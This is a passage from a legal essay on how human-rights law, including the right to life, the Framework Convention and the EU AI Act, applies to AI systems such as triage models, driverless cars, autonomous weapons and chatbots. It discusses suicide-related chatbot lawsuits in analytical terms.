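The family lost their claim under Article 2 because the judges were not persuaded that the police had reason to see a real and immediate risk to life at any decisive stage. But the judges found that the English courts had violated the family's right of access to a court by throwing out their negligence claim against the police without a full hearing.

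Under the "ought to have known" test, authorities cannot escape responsibility by failing to look for a risk. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a domestic-violence case, the Grand Chamber held that assessing the risk is itself part of the duty, so judges must examine whether the assessment was adequate as well as what the police did afterwards. They must do so without hindsight, based on what the authorities knew or should have known at the time. A police force that uses software to score reports of domestic violence would therefore have to defend the scoring, and a low score would not prove that nobody ought to have seen the danger.

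The court has since loosened the third and fourth elements. It has applied the test to killings by prisoners on leave, where nobody could have named the victim beforehand, and to suicide, where the danger comes from the person at risk. Under the fifth element, the police have to try but do not have to succeed, and the judges take into account scarce resources, unpredictable human behaviour and the suspect's rights. Reading everyone's messages in search of potential murderers would not be a reasonable measure.

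Strasbourg judges can still apply the test narrowly. A contributor to Strasbourg Observers criticised their March 2025 judgment in *Hasani v. Sweden*, another case about the duty to protect individuals, for taking "a narrow view of risk".

### Investigations and "life with dignity"

When the authorities know or should know of a potentially unlawful death, they must investigate. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the investigation must be independent, prompt and thorough, among other things, and should normally be criminal. The investigators should tell the family what they find and look for lessons that could prevent more deaths. The Committee extends the duty to deaths that private companies cause, such as private hospitals and transport companies.

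When a death involves AI, the investigation depends largely on what records the operator has kept. To find out why a model gave a patient a low score, an investigator needs the data it received, the version in use that day and a record of what the staff saw on their screens. If the supplier has replaced the model and deleted the logs, nobody may be able to establish the cause, even with full cooperation. A state that takes its duty to investigate seriously would need to require such records in advance.

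The Committee also reads Article 6 as an entitlement "to enjoy a life with dignity". This gives only limited support to the link between life and dignity that the Feasibility Study assumed when it put both in one entry, because the Committee's examples are about living conditions. It says states should deal with hunger, homelessness, pollution, disease and pervasive traffic accidents, and should ensure access to food, water, shelter and health care. The entitlement could cover a government's use of a faulty model to cut off people's food assistance, but it offers little help to someone who only dislikes talking to a machine.

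### A model that sends ambulances

An ambulance service might use a model to rank emergency calls by urgency. If the model was trained mostly on men's cases, it could give a low priority to a woman who calls with the early signs of a heart attack, and she could die because the ambulance takes fifty minutes to arrive.

If a human dispatcher had made the same mistake, her family would probably lose at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the Grand Chamber held that a state is not responsible for a health professional's error of judgement if it has made adequate provision for professional standards and for protecting patients' lives. The Court has made exceptions only in very unusual cases. In one, doctors refused an urgent operation to a pregnant woman who could not pay. In others, the authorities knew or ought to have known of a structural fault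 in hospital services that cut patients off from emergency treatment.

A model's mistake looks more structural than a tired dispatcher's misjudgment of one call, because a flaw in the model affects every caller with the same symptoms until someone corrects it. The family would still have to connect the flaw to this death and to a failure of regulation. They would also have to show that those who denied the treatment were fully aware that the patient's life was at risk without it, a condition the court developed with human staff in mind. A dispatcher who trusts a low score is not aware of that risk. Applied literally, the condition would defeat most claims about a faulty model, and the judges would have to decide whether knowledge of the flaw could replace awareness of the risk to the patient.

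The family may have a stronger claim under the ICCPR. The Committee counts foreseeable and preventable deaths caused by omissions as deprivations of life, and it regards any deprivation of life based on discrimination as arbitrary. If the service had never compared the model's error rates for women and men, it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

An ambulance service may still rank callers. When there are too few ambulances, someone has to wait, and the court leaves such priorities largely to the authorities. The German judges in 2006 objected to a state that would deliberately kill some people to save others, and a service that sends its only ambulance to the sicker of two patients is not doing that.

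### A driverless car

In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), a drunk driver with a long record of traffic offences killed a man. Croatia had adequate traffic laws, but the authorities had not enforced them effectively against this driver, and the court found a violation of Article 2. It held that states must have a suitable set of measures to reduce road accidents and ensure they work in practice.

A driverless car has no driver to fine or disqualify, so the authority that approves the software has to do most of the work of preventing dangerous driving. It needs evidence that the software is safe before it allows the cars on the road, reports of crashes and near misses afterwards, and the power to withdraw its approval. If it had all of these and used them, a single fatal crash would not put the state in breach of Article 2, which does not guarantee anyone absolute safety. For that reason, the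 court did not hold Romania responsible when a tree fell on a car on a main road. But if the same software had failed in the same way several times and the authority had left the cars on the road, the case would begin to resemble *Smiljanić*.

No Strasbourg judgment has yet settled what a "reasonable minimum" of risk would be for a self-driving car. The obvious benchmark is an ordinary human driver, and a government that kept safer cars off the road would also cause deaths. But a fleet might have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers overall and still regularly fail to recognise people in wheelchairs. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that people with disabilities are entitled to specific measures to protect their lives on an equal basis with others, so a good overall safety record would not be enough on its own.

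### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Whether the right to life permits its use depends largely on whether it is used in war or policing. The UN Human Rights Committee generally does not regard killing in war as arbitrary if it complies with international humanitarian law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat. In policing, potentially lethal force is allowed only as a last resort against an imminent threat. A drone that could lawfully attack an enemy tank crew might therefore be unlawful to use against rioters.

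General comment 36 deals with autonomous weapons in a single paragraph. The Committee is concerned that they lack "human compassion and judgment" and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop and deploy them without first establishing that their use would comply with Article 6 and other applicable international rules. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it is not a ban.

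Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, thought compliance might not be enough. He was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016, and in a 2013 report he called on states to suspend work on these weapons. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if such machines obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. His argument, which he developed in later articles, runs roughly as follows:

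1. Every person has dignity, including an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill.
2. Respecting that dignity means that someone must consciously decide that this person should die now, and must be able to decide otherwise.
3. A machine cannot make such a decision. It compares sensor data with a description of a target that people programmed in advance, and has no understanding of what a death means.
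4. A person whom a machine selects and kills has therefore been reduced to an object, or to a set of data points.
5. The wrong lies in how the decision came about, so it remains even when the target was lawful and the weapon hit nobody else.

Many of Heyns's critics dispute the second premise. Gunners shell positions they cannot see, and bomber crews rarely know anything about the people below. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that having a human in the aircraft makes no difference to the victims' dignity. Heyns's supporters can answer that a person at least decided on each of those attacks. Landmines are harder for them to answer, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, possibly years after someone laid it. They could consistently accept that mines violate dignity too, but then their objection is not specifically about AI.

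Another reply is that the commander who launches the weapon decides to kill, just as if she had fired a missile, and the machine decides nothing. This is convincing if she sends it against a particular ship that afternoon. It is much less convincing if the weapon searches a city for a month and attacks men who match a profile, because she does not know who will die, where or when. The disagreement is then about how much the commander leaves undecided when she launches the weapon, which is why diplomats and campaigners talk so much about "meaningful human control".

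The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry and take revenge. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, and most civilians would presumably rather survive than have a human decide to kill them. Heyns recognized this possible benefit but did not think it settled the matter. People disagree about whether a wrong in how people are killed can outweigh additional deaths.

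The German judgment of 2006 suggests a more modest version of Heyns's argument. The judges held that the state could shoot down attackers without violating their dignity, partly because the attackers could save themselves by giving up. A weapon that cannot recognise a surrender takes that option away. This is a good reason not to use such a weapon now, but it would not apply to a system that reliably recognised surrender. Only Heyns's third premise rules out every possible machine, and it rests on a claim about what machines can never understand.

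Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned campaigners in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, because other weapons are open to the same objection. Accountability is a stronger basis for opposing them. Human Rights Watch points out that the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute gross violations. Prosecution is difficult if no individual intended or could have foreseen what the weapon did. Human Rights Watch also expects that developers would need mass surveillance to train and test the weapons, which would violate privacy even before the weapons were used.

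Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Before a week-long conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the week. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement on preserving human control over the use of force, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act at once.

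The proposal failed. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Activists say that armed drones that can strike targets independently are already present in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely used. Article 6 and the laws of war still apply to those drones, but no treaty requires a human to make the decision to strike.

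### A chatbot and a suicidal user

The *Osman* test was written for police officers, but applying it to a company is instructive. Suppose a man talks to a commercial chatbot every night for several weeks. He mentions an earlier suicide attempt, then says he intends to end his life at the weekend. The provider's safety software flags the conversation as high risk, but nobody at the company reads it. The chatbot keeps replying, and the man dies.

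It is debatable whether the company *knew*, since no employee saw the flag, but harder to deny that it *ought to have known*, because it built the software to find this kind of conversation. For the second element, the European Court of Human Rights considers the history and severity of a person's mental illness, previous attempts, suicidal thoughts or threats, and signs of distress. A chat history may contain more of this information than a prison doctor hears. A stated intention for the coming weekend makes the risk immediate. The man is an identified individual at least in the sense that the company can single out his account, although it may not know his name or address.

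The last element is the most difficult. The company could have made the chatbot stop the conversation and direct him to a crisis line, or had an employee read the exchange. It could perhaps have called the emergency services. The first measure costs almost nothing, but the others are harder at scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Calling the police about all of them would seriously intrude on their privacy and frighten many who were in no immediate danger. The test requires only reasonable measures, but a company that took none would very likely fail it.

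The company has still not violated the European Convention, because only states have promised to secure the rights in it. If the man's family complained to Strasbourg about the company, the court would reject the complaint without considering the facts. The family would have to argue instead that the state had failed him. That would be difficult under *Osman*, because the authorities had never heard of him, and the court has mainly applied the duty to prevent suicide to prisons, military service and psychiatric care, where the state has people under its control or in its care.

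They might have a stronger argument under the state's duty to have protective laws. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to take adequate measures to prevent suicide, especially among vulnerable people, while respecting personal autonomy. A government that knew of repeated deaths and required nothing of chatbot providers could be criticized under this duty. If the company reports the man to the police, who then know of the risk, or if a public psychiatric hospital gives the chatbot to its patients, a public authority would also have to answer for what it did next. Otherwise, the duty applies to the company only through national law.

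### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families in the United States have used domestic law. The country is not a party to the European Convention, and its courts do not apply the ICCPR directly. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her claims under Florida law included product liability and negligence. The company argued that free speech protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

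The case closest to the imagined one is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their claims are for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company had not intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Deciding a negligence claim involves some of the same questions as *Osman*, such as what the defendant should have foreseen and could reasonably have done, but the duty comes from tort law and binds the company directly.

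By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to the Platformer article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. Florida sued the same month, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

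On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated closely, using the same lawyers and repeating long passages across their complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI points to its protections for children, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August, but some or all of the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then.

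California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations that the company made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public. Public nuisance is an old part of tort law that deals with harm to a whole community.

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the eight October suits rest on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The states are following a method that worked against Meta in New Mexico. That state argued that Meta had lied about how safe its platforms were for children, and a jury and then a judge ordered the company to pay a total of $942 million. The eight states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They are also asking the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that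 the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they used it. The second argument is strong in a wrongful-death case, where the family has to prove that the chatbot caused the death. It may matter less in the state suits, which could depend largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. A state might win on deception without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. A company that openly admitted its chatbot was dangerous would have a better defence against such a claim, but the admission would not make its users any safer.

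## How duties written for states reach AI developers

The families and attorneys general who sued Character.AI and OpenAI relied on American tort and consumer law, because no human-rights treaty gave them a claim against a company. Companies cannot join the European Convention on Human Rights or the ICCPR. These treaties affect an AI developer only when someone else acts on them, such as a parliament passing a law, a judge settling a dispute or a public office buying software. Companies can also voluntarily promise to respect human rights.

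### Legislation and court judgments

The most dependable route is ordinary legislation, and it begins with a state's positive obligation to protect people from each other. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually abused a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in a private care home. Dutch prosecutors could not charge him because the law required the victim to file the complaint herself, and she was unable to. Although no official had harmed her, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had violated her right to private life because its criminal law had left her without practical protection.

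For AI, the sequence would be:

1. A treaty obliges the state to protect a right, such as the right to life.
2. The government or a court concludes that existing law does not protect people well enough against some use of AI.
3. Parliament passes a law that tells developers or deployers what to do.
4. A regulator or court enforces that law against a company that disobeys.

The company answers for breaking the national law, not the treaty. A national law can make the company's duty precise and enforceable, but this depends on what the state enacts. The European Court of Human Rights generally lets states choose how to protect a right, so a government may take years to legislate or decide that its existing laws are good enough.

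Courts can sometimes act sooner by interpreting existing private law in light of human rights. In Germany's *Lüth* case (1958), a Hamburg official called for a boycott of a film whose director had made propaganda for the Nazis. The film companies won an injunction under the civil code, but the Federal Constitutional Court overturned it. It held that constitutional rights influence the whole legal order, so the civil judges should have taken the official's freedom of speech into account. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect, because the right affects a dispute between private parties through the interpretation of another law.

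*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is closer to AI. A private company monitored an engineer's messages, including some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using its internet connection for personal purposes. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but the Grand Chamber in Strasbourg decided by 11 votes to 6 that those courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not properly checked whether the company had warned him in advance, how far the monitoring went, or whether something less intrusive would have worked.

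A call-centre employee whose employer uses AI to infer her mood from her face could ask a national court to consider the same questions. If the court ignored them, she could complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but only against the state, not her employer.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has gone further with some articles of the EU Charter. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman applied for a job with a Protestant charity that wanted a church member. The court held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination by itself gave her a right against a private employer. It has not said the same about Article 1, on dignity.

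Lawsuits have drawbacks as a way of controlling developers. Someone has to suffer harm first and then find the money to sue. The defendant is also usually the organisation that used the software, as in *Bărbulescu*, and the developer may never appear in court.

### The UN Guiding Principles

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. Under these 31 principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The Guiding Principles use the word "responsibility" for companies, rather than "duty", because they create no new legal obligations. They set out what society expects of every company, whatever its size, even where the government neglects its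 own duties.

A company respects human rights by avoiding harm to them and dealing with any harm in which it is involved. How much it has to do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a business relationship. Suppose a developer sells mood-reading software to a call centre whose managers use it to punish employees who look unhappy. The call centre causes the harm. If the developer advertised the software for this purpose, it probably contributes to the harm, and it should stop contributing and help to put things right. If the managers ignored the developer's instructions, it may only be linked to the harm. It should then use whatever leverage it has, such as a threat to end the licence, but it does not have to compensate the employees.

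A company is supposed to find such problems through human rights due diligence, which has four stages:

1. Assess the actual and possible harm, with help from experts and from the people affected. The developer should talk to call-centre employees as well as to the managers who buy the software.
2. Act on the findings, and give someone the authority and money to do so. The developer might remove individual scores, for example.
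3. Track whether the changes work, partly by asking the same people.
4. Communicate the results in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

The company repeats this process as its products and customers change. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. An AI system that might kill a few patients would usually come before one that annoys thousands of customers.

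The Guiding Principles take their minimum list of rights from the Universal Declaration, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the basic labour conventions. The list includes the right to life but not the right to know or the right to refuse. Dignity appears there as the foundation of the other rights, so a company, like a court, would have trouble turning it into a separate test.

Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, doubts that the human-rights system has done much about AI so far. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), he points out that some major AI companies have adopted only very general human-rights policies, which do not explain which rights apply to their products or how. These companies also tend not to provide independent complaints bodies. He adds that human-rights enforcement usually waits for an individual victim to come forward,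 which works badly when the harm is spread over many people who cannot see how an AI system treated them. He suggests an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles, which would make the standard clearer. It would begin as non-binding guidance, so a company could still ignore it.

The Guiding Principles have occasionally gained legal force through national law. In 2021 a Dutch court used them to interpret Shell's duty of care and ordered the company to cut its emissions. An appeals court lifted the order in 2024, though it accepted that a company can owe a duty of care connected with human rights. A 2024 EU directive also made due diligence compulsory for some large companies. In early 2026 the EU narrowed this to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. It also delayed the start until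 2029. Beyond a company's own operations, the directive deals mainly with suppliers, so it would largely not cover what a call centre does with software it has bought.

### Public contracts

A public authority that buys an AI system still has its own human-rights duties, so it has a reason to pass some of them on to the seller in the contract. An ambulance service could refuse to buy a model for ranking calls unless the developer supplied error rates for women and men, kept logs and allowed an outside audit. The contract would then require the developer to do all three, even in a country with no AI legislation. The Guiding Principles encourage states to use their purchasing power in this way.

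South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff with facial recognition software that compared faces to a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to give details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that the police could not delegate their equality duty to a supplier. A force that wants to comply should therefore settle what the manufacturer will disclose before signing the contract.

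Procurement covers only what governments buy, and it works best when the buyer is large and well informed. A small town that wants an AI office assistant from a multinational will probably have to accept the company's standard terms.

### Voluntary commitments and the Microsoft agreement

Companies also make promises to the public and put conditions in contracts with each other. A developer's licence can forbid customers to use a model for covert surveillance, and the developer can cut off those who do it anyway. But the people under surveillance usually cannot enforce the licence because they are not parties to it. A public promise can have unintended legal effects, because consumer-protection law can punish false safety claims even though it does not generally require companies to make any. Several American states are now pursuing OpenAI on this basis.

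The Council of Europe has tried to work with companies directly. In October 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the agreement as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As announced, it commits Microsoft to working with the Council towards these aims, but not to ensuring that any particular product meets a human-rights standard. It also does not give the Strasbourg court power over Microsoft.

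An older partnership, dating from 2017, gives some idea of what such cooperation involves. The Council of Europe lists Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the partners. According to another Council account, the companies had mainly taken part in joint events, expert meetings and working groups that prepared standards. The Council has also called the partnership "pivotal" in shaping its AI treaty, which suggests that the companies were useful to the negotiators but also had some influence over rules that would affect them.

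Juncher (2025) argued in *Council of Europe Business and Human Rights Forum* that technology companies are now "systemic players" that shape nearly every part of daily life, and no longer just participants in a market, so an organisation that wants to protect human rights can hardly avoid talking to them. But the more power these companies have, the less sensible it seems to rely on their cooperation alone.

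### The Framework Convention

The Council's binding instrument on AI is a treaty, the Framework Convention. CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on what a legal framework might contain, and a successor committee negotiated the treaty. The Council opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, with 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers.

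The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation, states that no provision is intended to create new human rights. The aim is to apply each party's existing obligations to AI, so nobody can cite the treaty as the source of a new human right to refuse a machine. Canada had proposed a similar approach in 2021.

A party to the treaty must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report includes public procurement and contracting in this category, so the treaty would cover a developer that helps run a benefits system for a ministry. For all other AI activities by private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other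 appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

Those other measures can be administrative or even voluntary, according to the Council of Europe, but the obligation to address private-sector risks is binding. A government could therefore persuade its AI companies to adopt a code of conduct and argue that it had complied, though it would still have to show that the code dealt with the risks.

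The Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Treaty Database, contains three declarations, which differ in how they address private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

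### Canada's objection to "ensure"

The treaty's article on dignity is much more cautious than the drafts of March 2021. The first draft in the 2021 working paper would have required states to "ensure" that the design, development and use of AI systems respect people's dignity. Canada's worry that one offending system could put a state in breach depends on whether the state has a duty to achieve a result or only a duty to try.

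Under a duty of result, a state could be sure of complying only by policing every AI system in the public and private sectors, which Canada considered unfeasible. Canada offered the Council of Europe two alternatives. States could "provide that" systems must be designed and used in a way that respects dignity, meaning they would make this a rule. Or they could "seek to ensure" that those who design and use AI respect dignity in doing so.

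The objection relies on a more literal reading of "ensure" than human-rights lawyers usually adopt. The parties to the ICCPR have undertaken "to respect and to ensure" the right to life, and nobody holds a government in breach for every murder. The European Court of Human Rights has likewise held that the duty to prevent killings must not place an impossible burden on the police. But judges and committees took decades to work out such limits. Canada had good reason to want the limit in the text of the new treaty, because the treaty would have no court of its own and there was no guarantee that anyone else would work out the limits of a duty to ensure dignity.

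It got most of what it wanted. Under Article 7, each party must "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI activities. A state's compliance depends on the measures it has, so one company's offensive chatbot does not automatically put it in breach. The word "maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has, and the explanatory report also accepts guidance and other non-binding measures. The negotiators were evidently willing to use "ensure" elsewhere, since the articles on transparency and accountability require measures "to ensure" something. Canada's "seek to ensure" appears in the provision on telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

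The article no longer contains the 2021 sentence about treating people as "moral subjects" or the idea of reserving some tasks for humans. The explanatory report keeps something of both. It says AI activities should not dehumanise people, reduce them to data points, or make machines seem human in a way that interferes with dignity. This is recognisably the German object formula, but the report is not binding.

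Article 7 also belongs to a chapter of principles, so it does not settle whether dignity is a right in itself. Russia had denied in 2021 that it was, but the Council expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, before the treaty negotiations began. A state could most clearly violate the article by having no relevant measures or by letting its officials use AI to humiliate people. Between those cases and full compliance, governments have a great deal of discretion.

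### Exemptions and monitoring

The treaty does not cover national defence, which is also outside the Council of Europe's statute, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons in war. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international human-rights law. The treaty does cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and "dual-use" systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to security.

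The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, except for tests that could interfere with human rights. A laboratory training a diagnostic model would be exempt, for example, but would lose the exemption if it tested the model on patients in a way that could affect their treatment.

Monitoring relies mainly on the parties themselves. Each must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. A Conference of the Parties discusses problems, can make recommendations and helps settle disputes, which the parties are supposed to resolve by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty has no court, no fines and no procedure for individuals to complain to an international body. A party can leave at any time with a few months' notice.

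Each party must, however, have at least one independent domestic oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources. People must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. These provisions will matter more to a developer than the Conference if governments take them seriously, because a national authority can investigate a particular system. The treaty also leaves the older instruments intact, so someone whose state violated the European Convention on Human Rights by using AI could still apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

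### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty was not yet in force in early December 2026. By its second anniversary it had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The signatories are 15 of the Council's 46 member states, plus Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. A signature expresses only support and an intention to consider joining.

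The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026. None of its 27 member countries has signed separately, but under EU law, agreements the EU concludes also bind them. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly bulletin from its treaty office. The November bulletin listed no further ratifications.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. The treaty still needs three more ratifications, including two from member states. It will then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if three countries had ratified in the first week of December, the treaty would not have entered into force until April 2027. Switzerland has been discussing ratification. The United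 States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, has signed but not ratified.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, already does what the Framework Convention leaves to each party. It imposes legal duties directly on companies, including foreign ones that put AI systems on the EU market. In design it resembles product-safety law more than a human-rights treaty, and its requirements rise with the risk:

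- It bans a short list of practices altogether.
- It allows high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing, medical devices or access to public benefits, under strict conditions. Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Some deployers must also assess its impact on fundamental rights.
- It sets disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content.
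- It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

Most other systems face few new requirements. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans in the EU AI Act are the clearest case of dignity becoming an enforceable rule. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, say that manipulative, exploitative and social-control practices contradict respect for human dignity. The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by distorting people's behaviour, either through manipulation or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. It also bans social scoring, which the recitals say may violate the right to dignity.

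The Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics over time only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A benefits office that cut payments because of a claimant's unpaid parking fines could fall under the ban. One that looked for inconsistencies in her declared income probably would not, though its system might well be high-risk. This rule is more useful to a project team than a general warning against treating people as objects, because the team can check where the data came from and what the score leads to.

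Other bans rest on several concerns. The Act prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so the call centre's mood software would be illegal in the EU. The main reasons in the recitals are that the technology is unreliable and that employers have power over their staff. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act, so this ban would not cover a device that alerts lorry drivers when they are tired and need rest.

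The legislators also banned untargeted scraping of facial images, biometric systems that infer traits such as race or political opinions, and predictions, based solely on profiling, that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. The recitals on these rules refer mostly to privacy, discrimination and the presumption of innocence. The legislators did not need the concept of dignity to ban these practices, although all of them can be described as violations of it.

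The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed these rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments left the existing bans in force and added one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

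The delay affects the Framework Convention because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. If the treaty takes effect in the first half of 2027, much of the Act's protection will not yet apply.

### How much freedom developers keep

Critics say this leaves developers largely free to do as they like. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE welcomed the final draft but regretted that it does not cover the public and private sectors "to an equal extent", and adds that this could create a significant loophole. For example, the same faulty model can harm patients in a private hospital and a public one, but the treaty's obligations apply in full only to the public hospital unless the state has chosen to extend them.

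The weaknesses also add up, because a government can respond to the duty to address private risks with voluntary measures, companies can respond to those measures with a general policy, and no international court will examine either response. The Guiding Principles were meant to fill such gaps, but they depend on the same companies being willing to look for problems and publish what they find.

Supporters of the treaty can reply that a stricter text might have had fewer signatures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's coverage of public and private actors must be understood in the context of how states negotiated it. Human-rights treaties have always bound states first, yet companies now have enforceable duties on discrimination, privacy and safety at work because states legislated. The drafters also expect parties that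 do not currently apply the principles to companies to develop their approach over time, and the reporting duty gives other governments regular chances to ask about it.

This is a fair defence of the treaty's design, but it is a poor defence of a state that signs the treaty and then does nothing. Where a developer sells its product matters more than whether human-rights law is, in principle, addressed to states. A company that sells mood-reading software to European call centres already faces a ban and a large fine. If it sells the same software in a country with no AI law, only voluntary measures, employees there have the same dignity but may have no practical way to defend it.

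## The right to know that one is talking to a machine

The right to know has had far more success with legislators than the other new right that the Feasibility Study listed under dignity. Suppose a tenant reports a broken boiler through her housing association's website, and "Emma" replies that the repair will take three weeks. The right to know entitles her to learn whether Emma is a person.

This right does not cover everything the tenant might want to know about the association's use of AI. Labelling AI-made content concerns the origin of a letter or picture, whoever passes it on. Explaining a decision means giving the reasons for it, such as why the association gave her boiler a low priority. If a member of staff phoned her and read out a model's decision, she would not be misled about who was speaking, but she might still want an explanation. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention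 deals with these matters in three different articles.

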